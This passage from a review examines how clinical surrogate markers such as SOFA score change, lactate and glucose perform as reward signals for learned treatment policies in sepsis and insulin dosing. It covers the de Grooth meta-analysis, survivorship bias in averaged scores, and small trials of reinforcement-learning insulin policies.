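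Mortality was nearly identical in the two groups, at 26.5% and 26.6%, and the advantage came mainly from shorter organ support. A reward based only on survival would have scored the two strategies about the same and missed this benefit. The result is not evidence for lactate, because neither group had to treat towards a lactate target. It also does not show that refill itself caused the benefit, since the refill group followed a whole protocol with further tests to choose between fluids and drugs.

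### SOFA

The best evidence on SOFA comes from *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, in which de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) combined 87 trials that reported both SOFA and deaths. They asked whether treatments that lowered SOFA more also prevented more deaths, the property that separated drug A from drugs B and C.

For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio for death and the difference in SOFA between the groups, divided by its standard deviation. They then fitted a line across trials, giving more weight to those with more precise mortality results:

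$$\log(\text{odds ratio for death}) = a + b\times\frac{\text{SOFA}_{\text{treated}}-\text{SOFA}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the slope b were zero, a treatment's effect on SOFA would not help predict its effect on deaths. With a slope of 0.70, a rise in SOFA of one standard deviation goes with about twice the odds of death, since e^0.70 is about 2.

| SOFA measure | Trials | Slope b (95% interval) | Mortality effects explained |
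|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from the starting score | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |

The SOFA score on a fixed day is a fair predictor of which patients die, with an area under the curve of 0.73 to 0.85 in observational studies. Yet treatments that improved it did not reliably reduce deaths, and in many trials one outcome improved while the other got worse. The change in SOFA by the third day predicts death less well, with an area under the curve of 0.62, but treatment effects on this change were more closely related to treatment effects on deaths. A designer who chooses a reward marker by how well it predicts death could therefore choose the wrong one.

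de Grooth and colleagues recommend that trials use the change. This seems to support the many sepsis rewards based on changes in SOFA, but the support is weak. The two slopes come from different sets of trials, and their intervals overlap so much that the gap between them could easily be chance. Randomisation also gives both groups about the same starting score on average, so the difference in change should be close to the difference in the final score. When the team added the starting difference to the fixed-day analysis, the link to mortality got no stronger. The better result for change may therefore reflect which trials happened to report it.

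Even the 32% leaves most of the variation in mortality effects unexplained, though much of the unexplained variation is due to chance because half of the trials had 64 patients or fewer. The trials also measured one change over several days, whereas a reward function scores a change every few hours.

De Grooth and colleagues also appear to overstate how much one SOFA point matters. They equate a one-point difference in SOFA change with an odds ratio of 2. But they calculated the slope per standard deviation (2.64 points), so one point corresponds to an odds ratio of e^(0.70/2.64), or about 1.3. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, a treatment that lowers SOFA by one extra point would correspond to mortality of about 25%, not 18%.

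That is still 5 percentage points of survival per SOFA point, compared with 0.4 in the 2017 sepsis reward. This doesn't necessarily mean the 2017 weight should be higher, because the terminal reward already counts those deaths, and an average over many treatments may not hold for a drug such as norepinephrine, which raises the score directly.

SOFA appeals to researchers because it allows smaller trials. A trial needs about 110 patients per group to detect a one-point difference in SOFA change, whereas Finfer and colleagues planned for 6,100 patients to detect a difference of 3.8 percentage points in mortality. Developers of learned policies are also tempted to use a marker, since they can get results much sooner.

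### How early deaths distort later scores

A patient who dies on day 3 has no SOFA score on day 7. If researchers average only the survivors' scores, a treatment can look better because it killed the sickest patients. The next table shows two invented groups of 100 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Died by day 3, with a last score of 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Alive on day 7 with a score of 15 | 0 | 10 |
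| Alive on day 7 with a score of 7 | 80 | 80 |
| Average on day 7 among survivors | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Average if each death counts as 24 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Average if each last score carries forward | 9.2 | 8.9 |

Group A has twice as many deaths but a better average score among survivors. The ten extra patients who survived in group B are still very ill, and they worsen its average. Scoring each death as 24, the worst possible total, ranks the groups correctly.

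Carrying the last score forward also works here, but not always. If the patients who died had died suddenly, with a last score of 12, the averages would be 8.0 for group A and 8.3 for group B, and the group with more deaths would again look better. De Grooth and colleagues accept either method as long as researchers state which one they used, but found that only a minority of trials had done so. Researchers also need a rule for patients who leave intensive care, since excluding them removes the healthiest people from the average.

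The same thing can happen when researchers test a learned policy and report the average SOFA or lactate of patients still in the unit. The score of 24 is also a value judgement, because it makes one death count the same as a rise from 6 to 12 in three survivors. The weights of a reward function contain similar implicit trade-offs.

### A learned insulin policy in 16 patients

All of these trials tested rules written by people. Policies learned with marker-based rewards have had far less testing in patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested one in a small trial in Shanghai. Their program recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It learned from the records of 12,981 patients, using a model that predicts how glucose will respond to each dose.

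The reward depends only on glucose. For a reading of b mg/dL, it is −1 if b is below 70, and otherwise

$$r = 1-\frac{\min\left\{15.5,\ 10\left[1.509\left((\ln b)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2\right\}}{7.75}$$

In the published formula, 1.509 multiplies only the logarithm, which would make the reward −1 at every glucose level. The version above has one bracket moved, so the reward ranges from −1 to 1, as the paper states.

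| Glucose (mmol/L) | Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 36 | −1 |
| 3.8 | 69 | −1 |
| 6.2 | 112 | 1.00 |
| 8.6 | 155 | 0.54 |
| 11.1 | 200 | −0.50 |
| 12.2 or more | 220 or more | −1 |

The reward is the same for a mildly low reading of 3.8 as for a dangerous one of 2.0. The designers also trained the program to stay close to the doses doctors had chosen, which makes it safer but means that a good result can't be credited to the reward.

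The team first tested the program and doctors on 40 past patients, for whom a panel of specialists had set reference doses. The program's doses differed from the reference doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In the trial, 16 patients received doses recommended by the program for up to five days. The doctor in charge could reject any recommendation but accepted 90.2% of them.

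| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The primary outcome was average glucose, and the secondary outcomes were time in various glucose ranges and how much glucose varied. The team also recorded adverse events and asked doctors how satisfied they were. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients this is weak evidence of safety. Even at the 6.8% rate seen under the tight target in NICE-SUGAR, a group that size would have no cases about one time in three.

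The main limitation is the lack of a control group. The patients were in hospital to have their glucose controlled, ate standard meals and had their insulin adjusted twice a day, so they would probably have improved under any competent doctor. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that adjustment by clinicians would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11, and under the program it fell by exactly 2.5. The trial shows that doctors were willing to use the policy and that glucose fell while they did, but it gives no reason to think that the program did better than the doctors would have done alone. The team calls for a large randomised trial.

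Glucose is a more defensible target here than in NICE-SUGAR because these patients had no acute illness and controlling diabetes is meant to prevent long-term complications. Five days is too short to observe those complications, so the justification for the reward comes from other diabetes research.

The reward would be harder to defend in intensive care. It is 1.00 for the average glucose under the tight target in NICE-SUGAR and 0.73 for the average under the looser one, so the strategy with more deaths scores higher. Penalties for low readings could reverse this, but about one in seven readings in the tight-target group would have to be below 70 mg/dL, assuming the rest were at the group's average.

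*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents a learned insulin policy for surgical patients. In internal testing, the policy had an estimated reward of 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. In patients from another source, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02. Reviewers rated its doses as comparable to or better than those of senior clinicians for safety and effectiveness. Neither result measures outcomes in patients treated by the policy. In NICE-SUGAR, the tight glucose target raised the odds of death by 31% in surgical patients and 7% in the others, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.10). A trial of this policy would therefore need to count deaths as well as glucose readings.
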